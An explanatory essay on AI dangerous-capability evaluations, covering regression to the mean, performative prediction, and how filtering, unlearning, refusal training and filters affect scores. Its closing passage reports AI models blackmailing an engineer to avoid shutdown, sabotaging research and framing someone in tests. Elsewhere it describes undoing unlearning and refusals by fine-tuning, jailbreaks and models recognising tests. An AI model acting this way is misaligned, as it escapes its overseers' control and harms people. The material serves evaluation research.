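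Noise makes the first scores vary more than the true levels do. Variances add, so the standard deviation of the scores is the square root of 10² + 5², or 11.18. The threshold is 10 points above the average, or 10/11.18 = 0.894 standard deviations. About 18.6% of a normal distribution lies above that point, so the developers flag 186 systems.

Dividing the height of the normal curve at the threshold (0.267) by the share of systems above it (0.186) gives 1.441. Flagged systems therefore score, on average, 1.441 standard deviations above the overall mean. That is 1.441 × 11.18 = 16.1 points, for an average first score of 56.1.

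Noise contributes 25 of the 125 units of variance in the scores, or a fifth. With normal distributions, noise therefore also accounts for a fifth of the flagged systems' 16.1-point lead, or 3.2 points. The other 12.9 points are real, so the flagged systems' true levels average 52.9. Remediation lowers that average to 32.9, which is also their average second score. The total fall is 23.2 points, with 20 due to remediation and 3.2 to regression to the mean.

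The true levels of all 1,000 systems average 40, and those of the flagged systems average 52.9, so those of the 814 unflagged systems must average 37.1. The unflagged systems' first scores averaged 36.3 because chance lowered them slightly on average.

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | 186 | 814 |
| Average first score | 56.1 | 36.3 |
| Average true level at the first test | 52.9 | 37.1 |
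| Points removed by remediation | 20 | 0 |
| Average second score | 32.9 | 37.1 |

Linden (2013), in *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, gives the general formula for the expected fall from regression as Cσ(1 − ρ), where σ is the standard deviation of the scores, ρ is the correlation between two runs with no change in between, and C is the 1.441 calculated above. Here ρ is 100/125, or 0.8, so the expected fall is 1.441 × 11.18 × 0.2 = 3.2.

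The 3.2-point regression effect depends heavily on how noisy the test is. If the noise had a standard deviation of 10 instead of 5, the flagged systems would average 58.3 on the first test, but their true levels would average only 49.2, which is below the threshold they all appeared to pass. Regression would then account for 9.2 points. Linden suggests running the test more than once before deciding, which reduces the noise. With the original noise, averaging two runs lowers the regression effect from 3.2 points to about 1.7.

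The same reasoning gives a correction for a single system. *Statistical methods for analyzing change over time of continuous outcomes*, a review of methods used in health studies, describes formulas that shrink an observed value toward the population average according to the correlation between the two measurements. A system that scored 60 was 20 points above the average of 40. Since 0.8 × 20 = 16, the best guess for its true level is 40 + 16 = 56. If it scores 36 after remediation, the developer should claim a reduction of about 20 points, not 24.

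In the invented hacking case, the score fell from 60% in March to 8% in July. With 50 tasks, the noise is about 7 points. If the model came from a population like the one above, the best guess for its true level in March is about 53%, so luck would explain around 7 points of the 52-point drop and something else must explain the other 45.

That calculation needs a population, though, and it isn't obvious what population a frontier model belongs to. It could be the developer's earlier models or every model released that year, and these would have different averages. The calculation also assumes that scores follow a bell curve. Linden tried the formula on health scores from 118 people who had received no intervention. The scores were skewed, and the 34 people who started with poor scores improved by 8.3 points, but the formula had predicted 3.4. If most AI systems score near zero on a hard test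 and a few score very high, the formula could be similarly far off.

### Why first results tend to be too high

In the example, 62 of the 186 flagged systems, about a third, had true levels below 50. The test was unbiased for each system, but the flagged scores are too high as a group only because the developers selected them for being high.

*Why Most Discovered True Associations Are Inflated* (Ioannidis, 2008) makes this argument about research findings. An association usually has to be statistically significant to count as a discovery. If the study is too small to detect the true effect reliably, the association will mostly reach significance only when chance has exaggerated the effect. In Ioannidis's simulations the true odds ratio was 1.10, a very small effect. Among the simulated studies that reached significance, the median odds ratio was 1.51 with 250 people in each group and 1.23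 with 1,000 in each group.

Inflation requires both the threshold and the small study. If everyone reported every result, high and low, the average would be right. If an effect is so large that any reasonable study would detect it, the threshold excludes nothing and there is no inflation. The effect was that large at the Welsh nickel refinery, where nasal cancers were hundreds of times the expected number. Similarly, a model that completes 95 of 100 dangerous tasks when the threshold is 50 would have been flagged on almost any run, so its score needs little correction for the threshold.

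Ioannidis also blames flexible analysis. In one simulated dataset of 250 people, small choices about whom to exclude and how to classify a few doubtful cases moved the odds ratio from 1.48 to 2.88. Researchers looking for a discovery will tend to report the higher figures. An evaluation team that tries ten prompts and reports the best score runs a similar risk, since the top prompt was probably both better and luckier. The model above leaves this out, so its 3.2 points may understate the inflation in practice.

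First results can also be too low. Ioannidis mentions mislabeled exposures and discoveries that researchers make only after evidence has accumulated for a long time. In AI evaluation, weak elicitation lowers a first score, and this can easily outweigh 3 points of good luck.

Regression to the mean can be much larger than it is in the example. British authorities usually put speed cameras where there had been many accidents, so a camera is a remediation prompted by a bad result. Mountain, Hirst and Maher (2004), in *Costing lives or saving lives*, studied 62 cameras on roads with a 30 mph limit. Fatal and serious accidents within 500 meters fell by 34% after the cameras went in. They then estimated how many accidents would be expected at each site, given its traffic and layout, and allowed for the national trend. They attributed only 11 of the 34 points to the cameras, and even that could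 have been chance, since the interval ranged from a 26% fall to a 9% rise. The trend accounted for about 5 points, which leaves about 18 for regression to the mean.

Luck explained more than half of the fall there, but only a seventh of the fall in the example. Serious accidents were rare, with fewer than three per kilometer in three years, so a site's count depended heavily on chance. The score on a dangerous-capability test with 10 difficult tasks would too.

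The usual mistake with speed cameras is also the opposite of remediation bias, because people who credit the cameras with the whole 34% overestimate the effect of the remediation instead of ignoring it.

### When a sound test looks worse than useless

In the example, the flagged systems were on average 15.8 points more capable than the unflagged ones before remediation, but they score 4.2 points lower on the second test. Anyone who judged the first test by how well its flags predicted later scores would conclude that it had flagged the wrong systems. This reversal happens whenever remediation lowers the flagged systems' average score by more than 15.8 points, so a more effective fix makes the flags look less accurate.

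The reversal affects the flag more than the scores. Across all 1,000 systems, first and second scores are still positively correlated, because within each group the systems that did better the first time tend to do better the second time. But the correlation drops from 0.8 to about 0.38, and someone who saw only the lower figure would probably call the test mediocre.

The same problem arises in medicine with models that predict patients' outcomes. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts which patients with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure in the next six hours. When the model predicts a high risk, doctors give the patient fluids and a steroid, and the patient's blood pressure stays stable. In a later check of predictions against outcomes, the model seems to have overestimated the risk.

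van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out what such a check can show. They considered a model that splits patients into two groups, where doctors previously treated nobody and now treat the high-risk group. If the model becomes worse at telling apart the patients who will and won't have the bad outcome, then under their assumptions the new policy has helped. If it becomes better, the treatment has harmed the people who received it. They also proved that a model whose predictions match outcomes both before and after doctors start using it is useless for making decisions, because using it changed nothing.

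Their result depends on knowing that the doctors' policy changed and how. Without that knowledge, a bad first test can produce almost the same pattern of scores as a good one. Suppose the first test's scores had the same average and spread as before but were unrelated to what the systems could do. The flagged systems would still average 56.1 on the first test, but their true levels would average 40, the same as the other systems. If remediation then removed only 7.1 points, they would average 32.9 on the second test. The fall would again be 23.2 points, but luck would account for 16.1 of them.

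Testers therefore cannot tell from the flagged systems' averages whether a good test was followed by a strong fix or a worthless test was followed by a weak fix. The unflagged systems help a little, because they would average 40 on the second test if the first was worthless and 37.1 if it was sound. To distinguish the two cases more reliably, testers need evidence about the size of the fix or another run on the unremediated systems.

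### Updating a risk model after acting on it

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analyzed a similar problem in medicine, where hospitals periodically refit their risk models to recent data. For example, a model that estimates each patient's risk of an emergency admission might show that a certain drug raises the risk. Doctors then take patients off the drug, and fewer of them end up in hospital. Later, analysts fit a new model to patients' records from the start of the year and their outcomes by the end of it. Many of the patients recorded as taking the drug had stopped by February, so the new model underestimates the drug's danger.

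The original model estimates E[Y | X], the expected outcome Y for a patient with characteristics X. The refitted model estimates E[Y | X, do(old score)], the expected outcome when the old score is calculated and given to people who act on it. The refitted model may estimate this second quantity accurately, but a problem arises when the hospital replaces the old score with the new one, because the new score describes patients who were protected by people acting on the old score.

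Liley and colleagues then asked what happens if the hospital repeats this replacement every year. They assumed that a higher score always leads to a larger intervention. In an invented example, a patient's risk is 60% without intervention, and doctors lower it by half the current score. The first score is 60%, so doctors lower the risk by 30 points and the next score is 30%. They then lower the risk by only 15 points, so the next score is 45%. The scores continue to 37.5% and 41.25% and settle at 40%, where the model correctly predicts the risk that remains after doctors act on its prediction.

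If the doctors instead lower the risk by the full amount of the score, the scores go 60%, 0%, 60%, 0%, and never settle. Liley and colleagues proved that when the response is steep enough, the scores always end up alternating between two values unless they start exactly at the balance point. Even when the scores settle, the doctors are usually not making the best use of their limited effort.

They also showed that a better model can appear worse. In one simulation, they replaced a crude score that had two possible values with a standard statistical model. With no interventions, the average error fell from 0.124 to 0.056. When doctors acted on the crude score before the analysts fitted the new model, the new model's error was 0.197. A hospital comparing 0.124 with 0.197 would have kept the crude score.

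Remediation bias resembles the refitting error in that both treat a result measured after an intervention as if it described the subject before it. A developer could also fall into the same cycle if it concluded from the July score that the filter was unnecessary and removed it, because the danger would show up again in the next test. A developer that keeps its safeguards in place after a reassuring result avoids this cycle.

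The two cases differ in other ways too. Liley and colleagues study a statistical model fitted to many patients, whereas an AI evaluation measures the system directly. Their main analysis starts each round with new, untreated patients, while refusal training often stays in a model until someone retrains it, though they show that their equations can also describe lasting interventions. Once every doctor has the score, nobody can observe how patients would have fared without it, so Liley and colleagues suggest not calculating it for a random group of patients, who then lose any benefit it would have brought them. An AI developer can keep a copy of the March snapshot and test it again in July, with little harm to anyone, provided the copy is secure.

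### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave a more general theory. It calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that predicts a borrower will default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In a survey of the field, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) add a case where the prediction makes its outcome less likely. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and fill it up. A capability finding that leads to remediation is closer to the traffic forecast.

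Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace that distribution with one, D(θ), that depends on which model θ is in use. A model's performative risk is its average error on the data that its own use produces. They distinguish a stable model, which is the best model for the data it produces, from an optimal one, which has the lowest performative risk of any model.

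The two can differ, as one of their examples shows when numbers are added. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is 70% plus a tenth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 72.2% is stable, because the resulting chance of heads is also 72.2%. A forecast of 75% is slightly wrong, because the resulting chance is 72.5%. Yet the 75% forecast has a lower average squared error, because it makes the coin a little more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning, which means fitting the world as it currently is.

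In their main theorem, Perdomo and colleagues give a condition under which repeated retraining reaches a stable model. Let ε measure how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ how sharply the error curves upward around the best model, and β how much a change in the data can shift the slope of that error. If ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges on a single stable model, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to it by at most εβ/γ. If ε is larger, retraining may never settle.

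The theorem needs the data to change smoothly as the model changes, and thresholds break that smoothness. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount a result from the 1950s by the economists Grunberg and Modigliani and, independently, by Simon. If the outcome depends continuously on the published prediction, at least one prediction will come true after being published. Suppose an evaluator publishes a forecast of the level at the next test for a system from the example with a true level of 55. If the forecast is above 50, the developer remediates and the level will be 35. If it is 50 or below, the developer does nothing and the level stays at 55. No forecast comes true for this system, or for any other with a true level above 50 and up to 70.

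Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that accurate prediction is always possible, no matter how predictions affect outcomes. The proof uses outcome indistinguishability as its standard of accuracy. Under this standard, predictions must be statistically indistinguishable from the real outcomes as a set, but each one need not come true. Perdomo adds that predictions that meet the standard are often undesirable.

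Safety testers have even less reason to want their findings to come true. A warning that a product will help criminals succeeds if the developer prevents that from happening. Perdomo and colleagues treat stability as a natural goal. In safety testing, it would mean reporting the level of danger that remains after everyone has reacted to the report.

The theory differs from capability evaluations in two other ways. It is about predictions, whereas an evaluation measures what a system can do now and becomes a prediction only if someone reads it as a claim about later versions. The theory also assumes that using the same model always produces the same data. But the same score might lead to months of work at one company and a minor change at another, or the same company might handle it differently a year later.

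### Whether the effect is a bias

In statistics, bias is the difference between a method's average result and the estimand, the exact quantity a study is meant to estimate. A score can be biased only relative to an estimand, so whether the flagged systems' scores in the example are biased depends on which estimand the study uses.

| Estimand | True average | Error of the first score (56.1) | Error of the second score (32.9) |
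|---|---|---|---|
| Level before remediation | 52.9 | 3.2 too high | 20 too low |
| Level after remediation | 32.9 | 23.2 too high | None |

"Remediation bias" is therefore arguably a misnomer, because the second score is an unbiased estimate of the second system's level. *Diagnosing the role of observable distribution shift in scientific replications* (Jin, Guo and Rothenhäusler, 2023) supports this view. It divides the gap between an original experiment and its replication into sampling variability (including selection), measured differences between the participants, differences in how an intermediate step responded to the treatment, and an unexplained remainder. Each study can be right about its own population, so a gap between them does not mean that either was biased.

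People use later results to judge earlier ones, and if the remediation worked, they always underestimate the danger. Testing more systems makes the estimate more precise but leaves it 20 points too low. Statisticians ordinarily call a systematic error like this bias.

van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, found the same ambiguity in medical risk models. QRISK3 estimates a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. Its developers excluded people who were already taking statins, but ignored whether anyone started taking them later. The result is a risk under normal care, in which some people will get statins. It is a good answer for a patient who wants to know what will probably happen. A doctor who reads it as the risk without statins, and uses it to decide whether to prescribe them, will underestimate the danger and may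 leave people untreated who need the drug.

They list four quantities that such a model could estimate: the risk under normal care, the risk if nobody were ever treated, the risk of having the event before treatment starts, and the risk of either having the event or needing treatment. All four have counterparts for AI systems. For example, a regulator might reasonably count a product as having been dangerous if it scores above the threshold today or needed remediation to get below it. The 186 flagged systems would then still count after the second test.

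So "remediation bias" is a defensible name for the reader's inference, but it shouldn't cover all 23.2 points. The first scores were 3.2 points too high, which a retest of the unchanged systems would have revealed. A reader who averages the two results to be fair gets 44.5, which is 8.4 points below the flagged systems' original level and 11.6 above their current one. The average describes the systems at neither time, just as a pooled figure for the early and late workers at the nickel refinery describes neither group.

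Jin and colleagues' findings also give reason not to explain away every weak repeat. When they applied their method to several behavioral experiments, the measured differences between participants usually explained little of the gap, sometimes because the data were too noisy to tell. A difference between two studies may seem a plausible explanation but have had hardly any effect. Likewise, a developer's announcement that it has improved its safeguards does not establish that the safeguards lowered the score by 20 points, or at all.

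The second score is harder to judge if the estimand is the underlying hazard, meaning what the model could do for someone who got around the safeguards. The example assumes that remediation lowers the score by 20 points but doesn't specify whether it also lowers the hazard. If the developer erased the knowledge that the tasks require, the hazard is 32.9 and the second score is accurate. If the developer only added a filter, the hazard is still 52.9, and the second score is 20 points too low even for the current model.

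## What developers change, and which measurement each change moves

A fix that erases dangerous knowledge and a fix that only blocks requests can produce the same low score on a second test. The type of fix depends largely on when in the model's development the developer intervened.

Developers make a language model in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict a huge collection of text, which gives it most of its knowledge. In post-training, developers adjust the network with a much smaller set of examples and ratings so that it follows instructions and declines some requests. In deployment, they build the service around it. Developers can respond to a worrying test result with a change at any stage. The change may lower the model's underlying capability, its propensity to help with harmful requests, or only what an ordinary user can obtain.

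Underlying capability is the hardest of these to check. Elicitation includes fine-tuning, so a model that fails under every prompt may still have a capability that a little more training would bring out. Researchers therefore often judge how well a capability was removed by how much further training the model needs to perform as well as an unaltered one.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can delete material on a dangerous subject from the pretraining text so that the model never learns it. The model that failed the test has already learned from that text, so the developer has to train a new one from scratch. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes this as often prohibitively expensive when a problem turns up after deployment. A second test after data filtering therefore evaluates a separately trained model.

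In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They filtered the training data so that the models would lack knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Their stricter filter dropped every document with two or more terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. A gentler filter, used only in the last stage, passed flagged documents to a small classifier that let the harmless ones back in.

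They measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, against 25% for random guessing, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on a harder version, in which they never saw the choices side by side. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

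The team then trained the models further on the kind of text it had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with only post-training safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not much in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the computing cost of undoing the filter at under $100 in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They assume that the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that collecting such text is the real obstacle, since the WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make.

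Maiwald and colleagues found a similar pattern when they removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences, using models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. As the unfiltered models grew, they got better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The filtered models improved only 36% as much on viral proteins (interval 13% to 60%), but 99% as much on other proteins. Further training on the removed proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance and cost about $80 for the largest model.

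Developers can also filter training data by token (a word or part of a word) instead of by document. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. When they removed only the medical tokens, their largest model learned about as much medicine as an unfiltered model would with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Their scores were slightly lower in biology, with no visible loss in subjects less related to medicine.

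Data filtering may change propensity too. Rathi and Radford taught their largest models to decline medical questions. The model trained on data with medical tokens removed learned this better than the unfiltered one and declined about twice as often. The model trained on data with whole documents removed learned it badly and declined everyday requests almost as often as medical ones. So refusals may rise in a later test even if the developer has not changed its refusal training.

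All of these models are far smaller than the ones that companies sell, although the effect of filtering grew with model size in both studies that varied it. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports that removing material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons lowered accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, measured relative to random guessing. Outsiders seldom know whether a product's training data was filtered. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes Stella Biderman, a coauthor of *Deep Ignorance*, calling the companies "incredibly secretive" about pretraining, though it also notes that OpenAI reported filtering hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the data for an open-weight model (one that anybody can download). A team that gets a low score from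 a new model may be unable to find out whether filtering caused it.

Filtering removes knowledge from a model, but the model can still use information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard without a certain scientific abstract and easy with it. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. The same model could therefore fail a test without a search engine and pass it with one, though a person with a search engine could often find the same information without the model. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works much better on precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, than on propensities such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime.

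### Unlearning

Unlearning is further training meant to make a finished model worse at a subject. One common method, RMU, scrambles the model's internal response to text on that subject while keeping its response to other text steady. A developer can apply unlearning to the model that failed the test, which costs much less than training a new one. In an ordinary test, the effect looks much like that of filtering the training data.

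In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to an 8-billion-parameter model that had answered 70% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly. Scores dropped to between 24% and 32%, roughly what guessing would give. When they tried to recover the knowledge with specially constructed prompts, scores rose only to between 27% and 39%. When they altered the model itself, scores returned to between 57% and 71% for seven of the eight methods. The score for the eighth was only 36%, but that method had damaged the model so badly that the model often struggled to write fluently. A second team that could only send prompts would have found the knowledge almost gone in all eight cases.

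In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) report an experiment that helps to explain this. They trained a small model on English and Korean, and another of the same design on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until the two gave practically the same outputs, in Korean as well as English. No ordinary test of their answers could have told them apart. Yet when both models were then trained on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A new network that had been trained to imitate the same English-only model learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. The knowledge of Korean had apparently stayed in the bilingual model's parameters even though it no longer affected what the model wrote.

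Lee and colleagues turned this into a remedy. They first applied unlearning, then partly scrambled the network and trained it to imitate the unlearned version. At the method's strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and took 60% to 80% as much compute to produce. A developer that wants a removal to last may therefore need most of the compute it would take to train a new model.

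Two studies compared treatments by counting how many tokens of further training a model needed before it predicted text on the removed subject as well as an untreated model. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) also tested confining a subject to dedicated parameters during training, then deleting those parameters. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with suppression, in which the developer repeatedly pushes the model away from the subject during pretraining.

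| Treatment | Shilov and colleagues: biology, 254 million parameters | Glarou and Jaggi: medicine, 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning (RMU) alone | 13 million tokens | – |
| Data filtering alone | 85 to 92 million | 0.10 million |
| Data filtering, then unlearning (RMU) | – | 0.15 million |
| Dedicated parameters, then deleted | 92 million | – |
| Data filtering with suppression during pretraining | – | 2.09 million |

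Filtering lasted about seven times as long as unlearning in the first column, and adding unlearning to filtering gained little in the second. Suppression during pretraining was 20 times as resistant as filtering in the largest model and 3 times as resistant in the smallest, but it made the model somewhat worse at biology. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about one ten-thousandth of the model's original training text. The counts for filtering alone differ by a factor of more than 800 between the columns, probably because the teams used different subjects and texts, so a count from one study is a poor guide to the count in another.

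*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports that unlearning stayed robust as long as it did not disturb the model's general performance, and that robustness could collapse after a disturbance of as little as 0.1%. Earlier methods had usually disturbed performance much more. Later results are less encouraging. In *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), a new method slowed the return of the removed knowledge, but accuracy on WMDP-Bio still recovered to 58.4%, compared with 64.5% for an older method. None of the methods in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) withstood further training.

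Further training can also accidentally reverse unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, a related post-training method that garbles the model's processing of harmful text, quickly lost its effect when they trained the model on harmless encyclopedia articles. The same training did not affect their filtered models. If a developer's routine update has the same effect as the encyclopedia articles, the model could score higher on a third test than on the second, even though no one meant to restore the capability. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* points out that a developer that keeps control of the model can at least repeat the unlearning after each update with little compute.

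### Refusal training and filters

Refusal training is post-training that teaches a model to decline certain requests. It lowers propensity, and so reduces what an ordinary user gets, but leaves the knowledge in place. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) looked at versions of Meta's Llama 3 models fine-tuned to comply with requests. These refused much less often than the originals but did as well on multiple-choice questions about hazardous chemistry. Anyone who can fine-tune a model can usually reverse its refusal training cheaply, and users without that access can sometimes get around it with jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safeguards).

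Input filters check the user's request, and output filters check the model's reply before it is sent. Both are usually separate programs, so they change neither the model's capability nor its propensity, and they do not restrict a stolen copy. A developer can tighten or loosen a filter overnight, for instance loosening it after complaints that it blocks legitimate security work. Even on the developer's own service, people have found jailbreaks that take little effort and get past the filters, as Rathi and Radford note.

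### Limits on tools, access and release

A model that can run code and browse the web can do more harm than one that can only write, so a developer may remove tools or supervise their use. This makes the system around the model less capable without changing the model itself, and someone with a copy of the model can supply other tools. In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) tested a checker, which they also distribute, on four commercial models in 400 scenarios. When the checker reviewed each action in advance and sent blocked plans back for revision, unsafe actions fell from 10.6% of runs to 7.1%, and the models completed about as many tasks as before. A test of only the models' written answers could have missed this change.

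A developer may also restrict what each user can get from the system. Vetted security firms might get full answers about software flaws while everyone else gets a general explanation. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) built this distinction into the model. Their network has a small extra module for each sensitive subject, and training directs much of what the model learns about that subject into its module. The developer can switch the virology module on for a vaccine laboratory and off for the public.

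With 800 million parameters and four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity, the modular model performed nearly as well as five separately filtered models and took a fifth of the compute to train. With the module removed, it was about as hard to retrain as a filtered model. Poor labels also affected it less. When the researchers labeled only half the training text, the filtered models performed as well on the removed subjects as a normal model does after 85% of its training, compared with 60% for the modular model.

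In such a system, two testers with different accounts could get very different scores from the same product on the same day, and both scores would be correct. The restriction lowers what the public can obtain but doesn't make the developer's full system less capable, and the developer can reverse it by switching a module back on.

Withholding a model altogether keeps the public from using it but leaves its capabilities unchanged, so the developer's staff, or a thief, would still find everything that the first test found. If a company shelves its most dangerous models and releases the others, outside teams will test only the others, and the company's products will look safer than the full set of models it has built. The company can release a withheld model whenever it likes, but nobody can recall a model's weights (its parameters) once people have downloaded them. The developer therefore cannot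 add a filter to those copies after a bad result, or make people replace them with a safer version.

### Testing before and after mitigation

Several of these changes affect the service but not the capability, so one score is seldom enough. Bowen and colleagues argue that companies should report two. They define a pre-mitigation model as having no safety mitigations and refusing no requests. A post-mitigation model has had safety training or has filters on its inputs and outputs, and is normally the version the public uses. The pre-mitigation score estimates the harm someone could do with unrestricted access, for instance after stealing the model. The post-mitigation score shows how well the safeguards work. Like other evaluation scores, both are lower bounds.

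The comparison can change what a developer should do. A model with no dangerous capabilities and weak refusals may be safe to release, but its developer should improve the refusals before building a stronger model. A model with dangerous capabilities and strong refusals may be safe to offer through a monitored service, but the developer must guard its weights. If a model has dangerous capabilities and weak refusals, the developer should not deploy it in any form until it has better safeguards.

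Bowen and colleagues surveyed models that are now long out of date and found that few companies provided both pre-mitigation and post-mitigation scores. OpenAI compared the two versions of its o1 model in detail. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models, without stating how often they refused, and gave no post-mitigation results. Google tested only post-mitigation versions of Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities. Meta publicly described its weapons tests on Llama 3.1 in one sentence, without identifying the version tested, and in its cybersecurity tests the models "without guardrails" still refused some requests. DeepSeek and Alibaba gave no details of dangerous-capability tests on either version. Outside evaluators mostly tested post-mitigation versions, perhaps because they could not get access to the pre-mitigation ones.

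Bowen and colleagues also made the comparison on four commercial models. They had no pre-mitigation versions, so they estimated capability from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which the models almost never refused because they were innocuous. Then they turned the questions into open requests, kept the 39 that a safety classifier marked as unsafe, and recorded how often each model complied. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70% to 75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the unsafe requests and o1 with only 10% to 15%, or about 4 to 6 of the 39. The format of a test can thus affect whether it measures knowledge or compliance. Refusal training may cut the score on open requests nearly to zero without changing the multiple-choice score.

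One objection is that a company needs only one good argument for safety. If the model cannot do anything dangerous, it hardly matters whether it refuses, and if it refuses reliably, its capability may not matter. Bowen and colleagues reply that the measurement the company's argument doesn't rely on still helps with planning, since a failure to refuse that is harmless today would be dangerous in a stronger model. They also accept that a version of the model without safeguards is a security risk, and want companies to restrict access to it.

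There may be no pre-mitigation model to test. A developer may train for helpfulness, accuracy and refusal all at once, so the model never has all of its skills and none of its refusals. In that case, Bowen and colleagues write, the developer has to make a "helpful-only" version specially for testing. Because that version is trained differently from the product, it could be somewhat better or worse at the tasks for reasons unrelated to safety. A sensible check is to compare the two on harmless tasks of similar difficulty, where neither should refuse and their scores should be close.

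If a developer has filtered the pretraining data, the helpful-only version also lacks the removed knowledge, so comparing it with the product doesn't measure the filtering's effect. Measuring that effect requires a second model trained on unfiltered data, as in *Deep Ignorance*. If the product has both refusal training and content filters, the difference between the two versions' scores doesn't show which safeguard caused the gap.

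### Three fixes with the same public score

Suppose that the model in the invented hacking case completed 30 of 50 tasks as a public service in March, and that its pre-mitigation version completed 31. The developer then makes one change, and in July the public service completes 1. The other July scores depend on what the change was:

| The developer's change | Public service | Pre-mitigation version | Pre-mitigation version after brief further training |
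|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 1 | 31 | 31 |
| Unlearning | 1 | 2 | 28 |
| New model trained on filtered data | 1 | 2 | 4 |

After refusal training, the model can still hack as well as it could in March, but a tester with only public access would report that the service completed 2% of the tasks. That report would be accurate, but using it to dismiss the March result would be remediation bias. The July transcripts might show that the service declined 48 tasks, attempted two and completed one, in which case the tester has learned about its hacking ability from only two tasks. Readers could notice this only if the report counted refusals separately from failed attempts.

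The pre-mitigation score reveals the refusal training but can't distinguish unlearning from filtering. Telling those two apart requires training the model further and testing it again. The invented scores probably overstate how well filtering would work, because hacking draws on ordinary programming skill. Roland and colleagues warn that there may be no method that can cleanly separate a dangerous capability from a useful one that overlaps with it.

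The table below gives the usual effect of each change, assuming that the developer makes no other.

| Change | Underlying capability | Propensity | What an ordinary user can obtain | How easily it can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Falls, but only in a newly trained model | May shift as a side effect | Falls, unless the user supplies the missing information | By further training on suitable text; harder than undoing unlearning, but cheap in computing terms in the models tested |
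| Unlearning | Seems to fall, but much of it usually remains | Not the target | Falls | Usually by brief further training, sometimes by accident |
| Refusal training | Unchanged | Falls | Falls, except for users with a working jailbreak | By brief further training |
| Input and output filters | Unchanged | Unchanged | Falls, except for users with a working jailbreak | At once by the developer; anyone with the weights can leave them out |
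| Limits on tools or access | Unchanged in the model, lower in the restricted system | Unchanged | Falls for users under the limits | At once by the developer; anyone with the weights can add tools |
| Withholding the model | Unchanged | Unchanged | Falls to nothing | At any time by release or theft; nobody can recall downloaded weights |

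## Why a score can fall while the capability remains

A score can fall without any change in what the model can do. The developer may have trained it on examples so similar to the test that its behavior changed on little else. The model may recognize the test and behave differently. The second team may have fewer attempts or worse tools, or someone may have altered the test. Only the first of these is a form of remediation. The others, like chance, can lower a score even when nobody has responded to the first result, so a drop after a developer's fix may have little to do with the fix.

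### Training that fits only the test

A model that improves on its training examples may not improve in other situations. If the examples closely resemble the test, the model may learn how to behave in that kind of scenario and not much else.

This happened at Anthropic. In a study the company published in 2025, AI models placed in fictional dilemmas sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to train the company's Claude models out of this. At first, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time in three scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

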